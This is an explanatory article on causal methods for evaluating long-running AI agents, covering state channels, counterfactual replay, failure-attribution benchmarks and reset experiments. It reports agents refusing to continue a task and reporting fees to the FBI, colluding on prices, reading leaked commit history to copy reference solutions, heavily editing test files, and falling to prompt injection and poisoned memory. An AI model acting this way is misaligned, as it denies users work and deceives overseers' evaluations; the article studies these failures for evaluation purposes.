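# Causal isolation in the evaluation of long-running AI agents

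## Long-running agents and the routes by which their past affects them

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Some agents finish within a minute, but others work for hours or weeks at one job, such as maintaining a piece of software or answering a company's customers. Over that time they send messages, keep notes, write files and change records in other people's systems, and any of these can affect what they do later.

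Causal isolation means finding out by experiment which part of an agent's past produced a given behavior. The experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, lets the agent continue, and compares the results. Reading the record of a finished run takes fewer resources, but the reader cannot tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. The literature has no settled name for the approach. *ReplayRCA* (2026) and *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) call it counterfactual replay. The *ReplayRCA* version restores a run to an earlier step, substitutes one action, and lets the same agent continue. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) uses the term history manipulation for changing only the history the agent sees while leaving the world as it was. Researchers who remove a component,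 such as the memory store, and rerun the task usually call this an ablation.

### The agent loop and the harness

A language model on its own turns text into more text. The software around it, the harness, makes it an agent: it builds the model's input, runs the tools, stores the state and, as *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds, determines when the work may stop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

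1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request.
2. The model takes in the prompt and returns either a message to the user or a tool call, for instance a command that prints a file.
3. If the model returned a tool call, the harness runs it and appends both the call and its output to the prompt.
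4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model answers with a message and no tool call.

Codex sends the whole conversation so far with every request and does not rely on the server to remember earlier calls. The model's weights do not change during the run. Apart from chance in the sampling, the past can therefore affect the next action only through the text of the next prompt or through what the tools return. An experimenter cannot read all of that text because Codex passes the model's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form.

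Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one call, and a long job will outgrow it. The harness usually responds with compaction, replacing the long history with a summary that fits. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents a harness that checks for overflow on each pass through the loop. In Codex, according to Bolin, an early version of compaction had the model write a summary, while the current one calls an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. An experimenter can read and edit a written summary, but can only keep an encrypted item, drop it or swap it for another.

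Anthropic distinguishes compaction from a context reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty conversation and a handoff file from its predecessor. Its engineers needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it tended to wrap up work early as it neared the limit of its context window, and compaction alone did not fix this. Something that contributed to the behavior evidently persisted through compaction but not through a reset, and the comparison does not identify it.

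The harness itself also shapes behavior. Developers now train frontier models inside particular harnesses, so *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) treats the harness as part of the agent's behavior. A finding about a model in one harness may not hold for the same model in another.

### The channels

A channel is a route by which earlier events can affect what the agent does later. It needs something that writes to it and something that reads from it.

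| Channel | What writes to it | What reads from it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The user, the model, and the harness when it appends tool results | The model, on every call | Until the harness compacts, trims or ends the conversation |
| Compaction summary | Usually the model, at the harness's request | The model, on every later call | Until the next compaction replaces it |
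| Memory store | The agent, through a tool, or the harness automatically | The agent when it looks something up, or the harness when it loads entries into the prompt | Across sessions, until someone deletes or overwrites the entry |
| Files and scripts | The agent, users, other programs | The agent when it opens or runs them, and any other program with access | As long as the workspace exists |
| Outside environment | The agent, customers, staff, other software | The agent, through tool results | Indefinitely; nobody can undo some of the changes |
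| Hidden process state | Running programs, as a by-product of their work | The same programs; the agent meets only the effects | Usually until the process restarts |
| Tools and instructions | Developers, users, outside tool providers | The model, on every call | Until someone changes them, possibly in mid-run |
| Other agents and users | Their own experience, notes and instructions | The agent, through messages and shared stores | Independently of the agent's own run |

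The conversation is the most immediate of these routes and often the shortest-lived. Compaction is one way to trim it. Anthropic lists tool-result clearing, which removes old tool outputs, as a separate mechanism, and some harnesses keep only the most recent text.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, points out that a summary of stored material can lose the exact identifier or date a later action needs and still score well on tests of recall. A summary can also preserve a false statement after the message that contained it is gone.

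*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists Markdown files, append-only structured notes and SQLite databases among the forms a memory store can take. For an experiment, the form matters less than what causes the agent to read the memory. Some agents have to look up entries, but in *Agents' Last Exam* the system prompt has a slot for memory from earlier sessions, so the agent receives the entries whether or not it asks for them.

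Scripts affect an agent differently from notes, even when both are files in the same folder. The effect of a remembered fact depends on what else is in the model's prompt, whereas the agent can execute a stored procedure, with consequences in the world, as Ding and colleagues observe. It may run the code without ever rereading it.

The outside environment includes order databases, bank accounts and other people's inboxes. It changes while the agent is idle, and a payment or a sent message cannot literally be undone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish this environment from the hidden state of the running programs, such as open connections, caches and the position of a random-number generator. That position can determine whether a simulated tool fails on the next call.

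An agent's tools and instructions can change during a run. Bolin notes that a tool server can revise its list of tools during a conversation. If the user changes the permissions, Codex appends a message about the change, so an event in one channel is recorded in another. The histories of other agents can also affect an agent. A harness can give part of a job to a subagent, which works in a fresh context window, as Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes. The main agent then receives the result without the work that led to it. Agents that never exchange a message can still influence each other through shared memory. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which an evaluator's bias, stored in shared records, spread to later agents.

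### One wrong refund

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent, and its policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. On the agent's third day a customer asks for her money back on headphones she bought 45 days ago, and the agent pays her $180. The shop's engineers look back through the run and find four things, any of which could account for the payment:

- On the first day the agent told another customer that the shop accepts returns for 60 days. That message is still in the conversation.
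- The memory store contains a note with the same wrong figure.
- On the second day the agent wrote a script that checks whether an order qualifies, with the limit set at 60 days.
- The order record is damaged. It gives a purchase date 30 days too late, so the order looks 15 days old.

The case is invented, but Digital Today reports a similar real one, described by IBM vice president Suja Viswesan, in which a customer-service agent approved refunds against company policy.

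If the shop repaired all four faults at once, it still would not know which one to guard against, and the precautions have little in common. If the old message was the cause, correcting it in the conversation or starting a new one is enough. If a note was the cause, the shop should delete it and probably set a rule about what the agent may save, since every later session could have read the note. If the script was the cause, the shop needs to fix and test it, then search for other refunds it approved. If the record was the cause, the agent applied the policy correctly to a wrong date. Retraining or restricting the agent would not help, and the shop should look for whatever corrupted the database. A fresh agent with no history, notes or script, and with a correct record, might also pay the refund. In that case the fault is in the model or its standing instructions, and clearing the agent's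 history and notes will not fix it.

One fault may also have caused the next. The agent could have saved the note because of its first-day message, then copied the figure from the note into the script. By the third day, deleting the message would have no effect because the figure would already be in the script.

The problem is more serious if an attacker planted the note, or if the agent leaks a password instead of refunding headphones. According to Ding and colleagues, designers of agents that reset after each task usually argue that an agent is well behaved if its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are authorized. This argument fails for agents with stored state, because poisoned memory can affect what they do long after the attacker's session has ended. An evaluator who tests a fresh copy of the shop's agent will see correct refunds and may clear it for use, while the deployed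 copy, which has the note, keeps paying incorrect ones. An evaluator can also make the opposite error and blame the model for behavior that a file caused. In either case the damage is hard to undo, because only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded expose any mechanism for rolling state back.

### Vending-Bench

In February 2025, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) documented long runs that went wrong without a clear cause. In these runs, language models managed a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and sent a sub-agent to fill the machine. The harness gave the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history and offered three memory stores to compensate: a scratchpad, a key-value store and a searchable database of texts. A run could last 2,000 messages, and most used around 25 million tokens.

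Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But in its shortest run, the agent assumed an order had been delivered before the goods arrived, and the sub-agent could not stock the machine. The agent then declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime, and refused to go on when reminded. Other models failed in other ways. For example, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages of its worst run writing tool calls as ordinary text.

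Most of the failures began with the same misreading of a delivery date. It is much less clear why a run then went hundreds of messages without recovering, when checking the inventory again would have solved the problem.

Backlund and Petersson investigated whether the length of the input could explain why runs fail. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day on which sales stopped and the average day on which the context window filled up was only 0.167, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet sales stopped 51 days after the window was full. Nine averages are few for a correlation, but they are some evidence against the idea that a full window by itself makes a run fail. Backlund and Petersson also intervened on window size, running GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens as well as the standard 30,000. The agents with larger windows did worse, but with five runs per setting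 and widely scattered results, this only weakly suggests that something in the older conversation did harm.

The experiments did not vary other possible causes. The agent's own closure notices stayed in the context window for a while, the harness sent the same reminder whenever the model failed to use a tool, and the fee kept coming due. The scratchpad is a less likely cause for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote long daily summaries there but never retrieved them, although the text of each entry also stayed in the conversation until the window moved past it.

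Newer agents run vending businesses far more steadily. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that a real vending machine that an agent ran at Anthropic's office was doing so well after six months that "it started to become a bit boring." The simulations have become harder in turn. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a full simulated year with hostile suppliers and failed deliveries. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a test with competing machines in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another and began to coordinate prices. In such a test, a message from one agent might cause another agent's price.

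Better results have not made the remaining failures easier to explain. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models a network of 20 machines for 180 simulated days. All 15 runs ended above their starting capital, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a rule-based program. In one run, on day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four destinations when the warehouse held only three. The simulator rejected the orders, and the agent corrected them. On day 168, it issued the same four impossible orders and made the same correction. The agent had a notebook that survives compaction. It may never have written the lesson down, may have written it down and not reread it, or may have repeated the mistake with the earlier rejection still in its prompt. Shi and colleagues present the episode as an illustration that does not establish a cause and leave controlled interventions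 to future work.

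## Which causal effects can be measured in an agent run

A transcript records what an agent did with one history in one state of the world. A causal claim also concerns what the agent would have done if something in that history or world had been different, which the transcript does not show. Collecting more failed runs does not solve this problem by itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give the example of MAST, a catalog of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. It includes failures to verify results, but these also appear frequently in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run does not show that it caused the failure.

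### Finding the failing step by reading

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that measures how well language models can locate the cause of a failure from the log. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The correct answer for each failure is the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition is causal, but three experts applied it by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems, and discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. Each expert had been unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

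With GPT-4o, the best prompting method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best one for identifying the responsible step was right 14.2% of the time. When GPT-4o was given the whole log at once, it identified the step in about 13% of the logs from automatically generated systems, compared with 19% for random guessing.

Newer models find more of the steps. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report that GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of them in logs from the automatically generated systems. On the longer logs from a hand-built system, the best result was 39.3%, by Claude Opus 4.8. The procedure matters as much as the model. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.2 found 52.7% of the steps across both kinds of log when it traced how each step used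 the results of earlier ones, but 17.9% when it read each log in one pass.

All these figures measure agreement with what the experts concluded from reading. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such labels against the agent's behavior. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, restarted the agent from many points in each run, and counted how often it went on to succeed. Four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) read the same runs and marked the first mistake. If a marked step had caused the failure, the success rate should have been lower after it than before it. The measured rate did not fall at 107 of the 162 marked steps, and only 7 of the models' 188 answers pointed to the place where it fell most. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. When steps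 from a human annotator's labels were tested, the rate did not fall at 5 of 10.

Some of these zeros may hide small drops, since most estimates rest on only about 16 restarts on each side of the step. A true zero also doesn't show that the step was harmless, because the success rate before the step already reflects what the agent is likely to do next. If the agent makes the same mistake nearly every time it reaches that point, its success rate is about as low before the mistake as after it, even though correcting the step might rescue the run. Shen and colleagues compare the step with the agent's usual behavior, whereas the Who&When definition compares it with a correct action, so a step can matter by one measure and not by the other.

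Reading a run's transcript is still useful for forming hypotheses. *VERSE* (2026), which reran recorded coding runs, found that a reader can identify the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened.

### Patterns that come from the benchmark

A high score for locating failures can also reflect where in a run the labels tend to fall. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run. They used failed runs from τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The rule was right 67% of the time for Llama-3.1-70B on the airline tasks, and 88% and 96% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B on the airline and shop tasks. On these three sets, it beat every other method they tested, including a GPT-4o judge.

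The rule works because of a labeling convention. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while the customer's goal was still achievable, so no single action had made success impossible. In such cases, the convention is to label the point where the agent gave up, which is almost always at the end of the run. In a larger set of 596 failures by Llama-3.1-8B, replay confirmed a step that made success impossible in only 66. On a small sample of failures with a confirmed step, the best rule based on position scored 44%, compared with 42.5% for random guessing.

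The range of 67% to 96% applies only to those three sets, though *ReplayRCA* cites it as if it applied to existing benchmarks generally. On Who&When, the best rules of this kind score 12% and 16%, so they cannot explain the higher scores of 2026 models there.

Other benchmarks have different shortcuts. In Who&When Pro, the designers insert an error into a run, so they know where it is. Deng and colleagues reach 80.3% on a sample of its text runs. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of its eight text systems, the agent's written reasoning stops at the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning is correct in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained small models on these labels. The models scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, without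 that training, lost at most 9. This dependence was not visible in the original scores and appeared only when Xu and Gao changed the transcript without changing the error.

The same problem affects claims about channels. *ActBench* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of tasks for testing agent safety. One task in each pair is harmless, and the other is a copy with an attack planted where the agent will find it, such as in a file or an online service's response. Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked which channel carried the successful attacks. Of 9,199 unsafe runs, 84.9% involved an attack in a service response, which might suggest that agents trust outside services too much.

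However, the designers had put the attack in a service response in 225 (84.6%) of the 266 pairs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. The success rates were almost the same, at 58% for attacks through services (7,810 of 13,500) and 56% for attacks through files, memory and tool descriptions (1,389 of 2,460). After adjustment for the type of attack and the behavior it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data are consistent with either a lower risk from service responses or a considerably higher one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp declared the comparison non-evaluable, partly because they could identify when the agent first encountered the attack in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the others.

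The 84.9% is the share of successful attacks that came through a service. A security team deciding which channel to protect needs to know how likely an attack is to succeed once it has been placed in a service response. An experiment can measure that by placing the same attack in different channels.

### A run as a causal model

A structural causal model describes how each quantity in a system arises from other quantities and chance. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, a tool for rerunning agents from a chosen step, applies this to an agent run. At each step t the model has three parts, and the run as a whole has an outcome:

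- The state sₜ is everything the agent decides from, including its instructions, tool descriptions and message history.
- The action aₜ is a random draw from the agent's policy π, written aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ). The same state can lead to different actions.
- The observation oₜ is the result that the tool returns.
- The outcome y is a score between 0 and 1 for the whole run, for example 1 if the agent paid a wrong refund and 0 if it did not.

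For an agent with a long past, it helps to treat the history the agent sees and the state of the world as separate variables. The world affects the agent only through observations, so an error in an order record can sit in the database for days and have no effect until a tool call brings it into the conversation.

The do-operation, written do(H = h), represents an intervention in which the experimenter sets the history H to the value h, regardless of what would normally determine it, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This differs from selecting runs in which H happened to equal h. Suppose the shop compares conversations that contain a wrong statement about returns with conversations that do not. If the agent is more likely to make such statements to persistent customers, and persistent customers are also more likely to get refunds, the comparison would find a difference even if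 the statement had no effect. Setting the history by intervention breaks its link with the customer's persistence.

Because the agent's actions are random, an intervention can lead to different outcomes, and the experimenter has to estimate their probabilities from repeated runs. Comparing these runs with the original one can be badly misleading. For example, suppose step 9 decides the outcome, with a 50% chance of failure, and step 2 is irrelevant. The original run failed. When the experimenter goes back to step 2 and lets the agent choose again, only half the new runs fail. Step 2 seems to have a 50-point effect, but the improvement comes entirely from rerunning step 9. Shah identifies this problem with resampling a step and letting the run continue. Starting both arms of the experiment afresh from the same step, with the change in only one, avoids the problem because step 9 is rerun in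 both.

The measured effect also depends on the rule for what happens after the intervention. The definition that Zhang and colleagues use for Who&When adjusts the later actions so that they are correct too, which tests whether the run could still have succeeded. Letting the same agent continue tests whether that agent would have succeeded, and the result can differ if the agent tends to make a second mistake.

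### The refund as a two-by-two experiment

The headphone refund shows how the different effects relate. The details and figures are invented. This version leaves out the saved note and the script, and gives the other two faults a common cause. On its first day, the agent misreads the returns policy. It tells a customer the wrong limit, and changes the purchase dates in the order records to 30 days later so that the shop's software will accept returns made within that limit. On the third day, the customer with the headphones makes the same request as in the earlier version.

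The experimenters prepare four versions of the moment before her request, one for each combination of clean or bad history and clean or bad records. They run the agent many times from each version and count how often it pays.

| Wrong refunds | Clean records | Bad records |
|---|---|---|
| Clean history | 4% | 24% |
| Bad history | 10% | 60% |

Let H stand for the history, R for the records, and Y = 1 for a wrong refund. Each cell is then an interventional probability:

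p(h, r) = P(Y = 1 | do(H = h, R = r))

The total effect of an event is the change in outcome when the experimenter alters the event and lets all its consequences follow. Here, the event is the first-day misreading. If it affects the refund only through the history and the records, preventing it would leave both clean:

Total effect = p(bad, bad) − p(clean, clean) = 60 − 4 = 56 percentage points

The total effect of the wrong advice depends on whether the advice caused the damage to the records. If unrelated software had damaged them, 56 points would be the joint effect of two separate events. The total effect of the advice would be smaller, because the records would have been damaged even without it.

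A controlled direct effect changes one channel and holds the others at fixed values. For the history, with the records fixed at r, it is:

CDE(r) = p(bad, r) − p(clean, r)

The bad history adds 10 − 4 = 6 points when the records are clean and 60 − 24 = 36 points when they are bad. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives only one must also state the condition of the records. An evaluator who tests the agent against a freshly restored database would find the 6-point effect and could easily conclude that old conversations hardly matter. But in the deployed system, where the records are still bad, removing the old conversation would prevent more than half of the wrong refunds.

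The interaction is the difference between these two direct effects:

Interaction = p(bad, bad) − p(bad, clean) − p(clean, bad) + p(clean, clean) = 60 − 10 − 24 + 4 = 30 points

If the effects of the two faults were additive, together they would produce wrong refunds 30% of the time (the 4% baseline, plus 6 points for the history and 20 for the records), but the actual rate is 60%.

However, whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. The bad history multiplies the refund rate by 2.5 both with clean records (from 4% to 10%) and with bad records (from 24% to 60%), so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio. Percentage points are more useful to the shop because it loses money on each wrong refund. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent combines two pieces of misleading information in some special way should be more cautious about the 30-point interaction.

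Interactions also make it hard to divide responsibility. Starting from the damaged situation, repairing only the history prevents 36 points of wrong refunds, and repairing only the records prevents 50. These add up to 86 points, although there are only 56 to prevent. Shah describes the extreme case, in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible, and their shares add up to twice the effect.

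The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, removes the double counting. It adds the faults one at a time, measures how much each raises the rate, and averages each fault's increase over every possible order. In the refund case, the history raises the rate by 6 points if it is added first and by 36 if it is added after the records. The records raise it by 20 points if they are added first and by 50 if they are added second.

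Share of history = ½ × (6 + 36) = 21 points

Share of records = ½ × (20 + 50) = 35 points

The shares add up to the total of 56. For any number n of faults, let v(S) be the outcome rate when only the faults in the set S are present. The share of fault i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other faults, and |S| is the number of faults in the set. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly those faults come before i.

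An exact calculation requires a rate for every combination of faults. That means four arms for two faults, 16 for the original refund case with its note and script, and 1,024 for ten possible causes. Shah therefore estimates the shares from a random sample of orderings of the faults.

Shapley shares are easy to misuse. Correcting the history reduces wrong refunds by 36 points if the records are still bad and by 6 if someone has already fixed them. Its Shapley share is the average, 21 points, which no available repair achieves. Weighting each order equally is a convention for dividing credit fairly and doesn't reflect how often each situation arises. The shop should use the direct effects to decide what to fix first. Shapley shares are better suited to a summary in which the contributions have to add up, such as a breakdown of an incident's causes.

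These numbers give only a range for the probability that the bad history caused the one refund the shop is investigating. Out of 100 runs with both faults, about 60 end in a wrong refund. If the same runs had a clean history but still had bad records, about 24 would. So at most 24 of the 60 refunds would have happened anyway, and at least 36 needed the bad history. For a refund drawn at random from those 60, the probability that the agent would have refused it with a clean history is therefore at least 36/60, or 60%. It could be as high as 100%, because the 24 runs that end in a refund with a clean history might all be runs that would not with a bad history. More runs would make the estimated refund rates of 60% and 24% more precise, but they would not show where in this range the probability lies.

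### Repaired histories in a damaged world

The cell that deserves particular suspicion pairs altered dates with a conversation in which the agent had always understood the policy. In the invented story, the same misreading produced both the wrong advice and the altered dates, so no real run would reach the third day with that pairing. The experimenters can create it by editing the conversation and leaving the database alone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such a pairing "off-support", meaning outside the range of situations that the system produces.

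The opposite combination is more plausible. If staff restored the database from a backup overnight, the agent would continue with a bad history but clean records.

The 24% rate comes from the artificial combination. The 36-point effect of history, the 20-point effect of records, the interaction and both Shapley shares all depend on this rate, but the total effect of 56 points does not.

The artificial arm can also change the agent's behavior in an unintended way. The original history shows that the agent changed the dates itself. Without that explanation in the repaired history, the agent may notice that the date in the record does not match the customer's receipt and pass the case to a person. Some of the fall from 60% to 24% would then come from the mismatch between the conversation and the database, but the experimenters would wrongly attribute all of it to removing the bad advice.

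The 36-point effect is still useful in practice. The shop could edit the conversation today and leave the records for later, and the experiment predicts what would happen if it did. The experiment does not measure how many wrong refunds the shop would have avoided if the agent had read the policy correctly. To measure that, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, the experimenters have to start from a point before the mistake, or change the history and the state of the world together.

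The experiment's design alone cannot show whether a combination is off-support, because that depends on the deployment. If a faulty database update sometimes shifts purchase dates while the agent's conversation is clean, the 24% arm represents a real situation, and the shop's incident records could show how often it occurs.

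## Resetting the environment between tasks

Most agent benchmarks restore the starting state before every task, which removes the agent's past. An experimenter can turn such a benchmark into a test of carried state by leaving out the reset in half of the runs. The same agent then does the same tasks twice, once in separate fresh sessions and once in a single session that continues from task to task. The steps are:

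1. Choose tasks that already have automatic graders and share an environment, such as one user's phone or one code repository.
2. Order the tasks so that a correct solution to one never makes a later one impossible.
3. In the reset arm, run each task in a fresh session.
4. In the persistent arm, start clean and run the whole sequence in one session.
5. Keep the model, harness, tasks and graders the same in both arms.
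6. Repeat both arms several times, and compare each task's success rate in the persistent arm with the rate for the same task in the reset arm.

Comparing each task with itself is essential because the later tasks in a sequence may simply be harder. For task i, the gap is:

Δᵢ = success rate in the persistent arm − success rate in the reset arm

The main result is usually the average gap over all tasks, and a negative average means the carried state hurt performance. Tasks in the same sequence share a history, so the margin of error must be calculated using sequences, rather than individual tasks, as the unit.

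In the persistent arm, the agent produces its own history, which matches the files and records it left behind. The experiment therefore avoids the refund case's artificial pairing of a repaired conversation with a damaged database. This holds only if the reset is complete.

### What different resets clear

| Reset | Channels it cuts | Channels it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Conversation history, compaction summary | Memory store, files, outside environment |
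| Fresh session with an empty workspace | The above, plus the memory store, files and scripts, and usually running programs | Outside environment |
| Full reset | The above, plus the simulated databases, accounts and apps | Anything outside the sandbox |
| Mid-run restart of the code environment | Variables and running programs | Conversation history, and usually saved files |

In the original refund case, a new conversation would remove the agent's wrong message but leave the note, the script and the damaged order record. An empty workspace would remove the note and the script too. If the wrong refunds then stopped, the shop would know that the damaged record alone was not enough to cause them, but not which of the other three faults mattered.

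If a partial reset restores the repository but keeps the conversation, the agent may remember making a change that is no longer there. The experimenter can tell the agent about the restoration, but that message adds another difference between the experimental arms.

### Up to 40 tasks in one session

The largest experiment of this kind is *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), which used two existing benchmarks. GAIA2 simulates a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts, and its Search and Execution tasks ask the agent to find information or make changes. The persistent arm had 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks, and everything carried over between tasks, including the state of the apps. SWE-Bench Pro consists of real software issues, which *No Reset* arranged into 11 sequences of up to 40. In these sequences, the conversation and the agent's home directory carried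 over, but the harness restored the repository to the correct starting version before each issue and told the agent it had done so.

| Success rate, reset → persistent | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% → 86.2% | 83.2% → 80.2% | 51.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% → 92.1% | 70.9% → 68.2% | 53.8% → 53.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% → 76.0% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 50.4% → 44.3% |

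On average, Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 points, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. DeepSeek's 95% interval includes zero on GAIA2 Execution but not for its other two losses. The state of the repository cannot explain the loss on SWE-Bench Pro, because both arms started each issue from the same code.

A model's average score can stay stable while its results become less consistent from run to run. The share of tasks that a model solved in every run fell in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task set. The clearest case is GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. In both arms it solved 60.2% of the issues at least once in three runs, but the share it solved all three times fell from 44.5% to 36.9%, so the share it solved in only one or two runs rose from 15.7% to 23.3%. Froger and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

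The models also produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens per task in the persistent arm. On GAIA2 the reduction began at the second task, long before the context window was full, so a shortage of space cannot explain it. On SWE-Bench Pro the models looked at 24% to 32% fewer files, apparently because they already knew the code. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did less work with almost no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its output the most and edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in the reset arm.

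The agents also reused scripts. In one GAIA2 sequence, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in the home directory, so later tasks could use it and miss every contact after the 130th. Among 1,574 persistent runs with similar scripts, those with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those that checked whether they had retrieved every record. Froger and colleagues call this comparison observational. It pools different models and tasks without adjustment, so a weaker model might both write worse scripts and fail more often for other reasons. To measure the script's effect, an experimenter would have to run the same task from the same home directory, changing only the version of the script.

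Froger and colleagues also varied the size of the context window, which was normally 200,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a window of 1 million tokens let the agents keep nearly all of their history, and every model did worse than in the reset arm. GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1. A persistent session can therefore lower scores even when the harness summarizes almost nothing. The result does not rule out some harm from summaries at the standard size, because enlarging the window both removes summaries and adds old text. On GAIA2, a window of 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points even in the reset arm, because single tasks no longer fit.

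Training can reduce the gap. Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model, fell from 45.8% to 25.6% on SWE-Bench Pro when its sessions persisted. Further training on separate tasks left the gap at 21.9 points, but training on sequences of tasks that followed a long earlier session narrowed it to 6.0. Most of that improvement came from the long earlier session, since training on single tasks that followed one narrowed the gap to 6.3 points.

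The most important result for safety evaluation comes from a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their analysis. A faulty container had left the repositories' hidden commit history readable. In the persistent arm, agents learned from the early tasks to look there for the reference solutions, and by the third task they succeeded every time. Agents in the reset arm never did this, because each reset erased what they had found. A benchmark that always resets the environment can therefore miss cheating that takes agents more than one task to learn.

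### Inheriting a flawed repository

In SWE-Bench Pro's persistent arm, the agent never had to live with its own code. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, tested what happens when it does. They collected 100 chains of three to five related bugs from 54 Python projects and gave each bug to the agent under three conditions:

- **Corrected repository, fresh conversation.** The repository contained the developers' own fixes for all earlier bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs.
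- **Own repository, fresh conversation.** The repository contained whatever the agent had done about the earlier bugs. The rate fell to 36.5%.
- **Own repository, same conversation.** The agent also kept its conversation from the earlier bugs. The rate was 36.9%.

These are averages over three ways of managing the conversation and seven models: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, Gemini-3.1-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. All 21 combinations did worse with the agent's own repository.

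Results on the first bug in each chain are a check on the design, because the agent has not changed anything yet, so the arms should give the same result. The results were close, with GPT-5.5 fixing 61.2% of first bugs in the corrected arm and 62.5% in the arm with its own repository and a fresh conversation. By the third bug, the rates were 75.9% and 28.2%.

Unlike a full reset, this design separates the effect of the repository from that of the conversation. When both arms started with a fresh conversation, using the agent's own repository instead of a corrected one lowered scores by 22.4 points. When both arms used the agent's own repository, keeping the conversation raised scores by 0.4 points on average, although GPT-5.5 gained 4.6. The design does not test a corrected repository with the old conversation. The persistent arm of *No Reset* on SWE-Bench Pro comes close to that condition,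 and there Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost less than a point. The models, tasks and harnesses differ, so the two experiments cannot be combined into a two-by-two design. Still, both suggest that the code that agents leave behind lowers their scores more than the old conversation does, with DeepSeek v4 Pro a partial exception.

The 22.4-point gap combines the effects of damage and unfinished work, because a corrected repository has neither. When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a particular file, the agent had earlier changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In some chains, the description of an earlier bug may not have mentioned the work that a later test required. The choice of chains also favors a large gap, because Jin and colleagues kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of its bugs in the corrected arm. This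 excluded chains that were hard even with a sound repository.

They classify 318 of 663 later failures (48%) as errors caused by the chain, because the same agent fixed the same bug in the corrected arm. Agents are inconsistent, so some of these pairs of results would occur even if the two repositories were identical. The difference between the arms' success rates is better evidence, as is the rate at which agents fixed every bug in a chain, which was 20.0% with corrected repositories and 17.0% with the agents' own. An agent that fixes every bug never inherits a failed fix, so one would expect this second difference to be small if the harm came from earlier failures.

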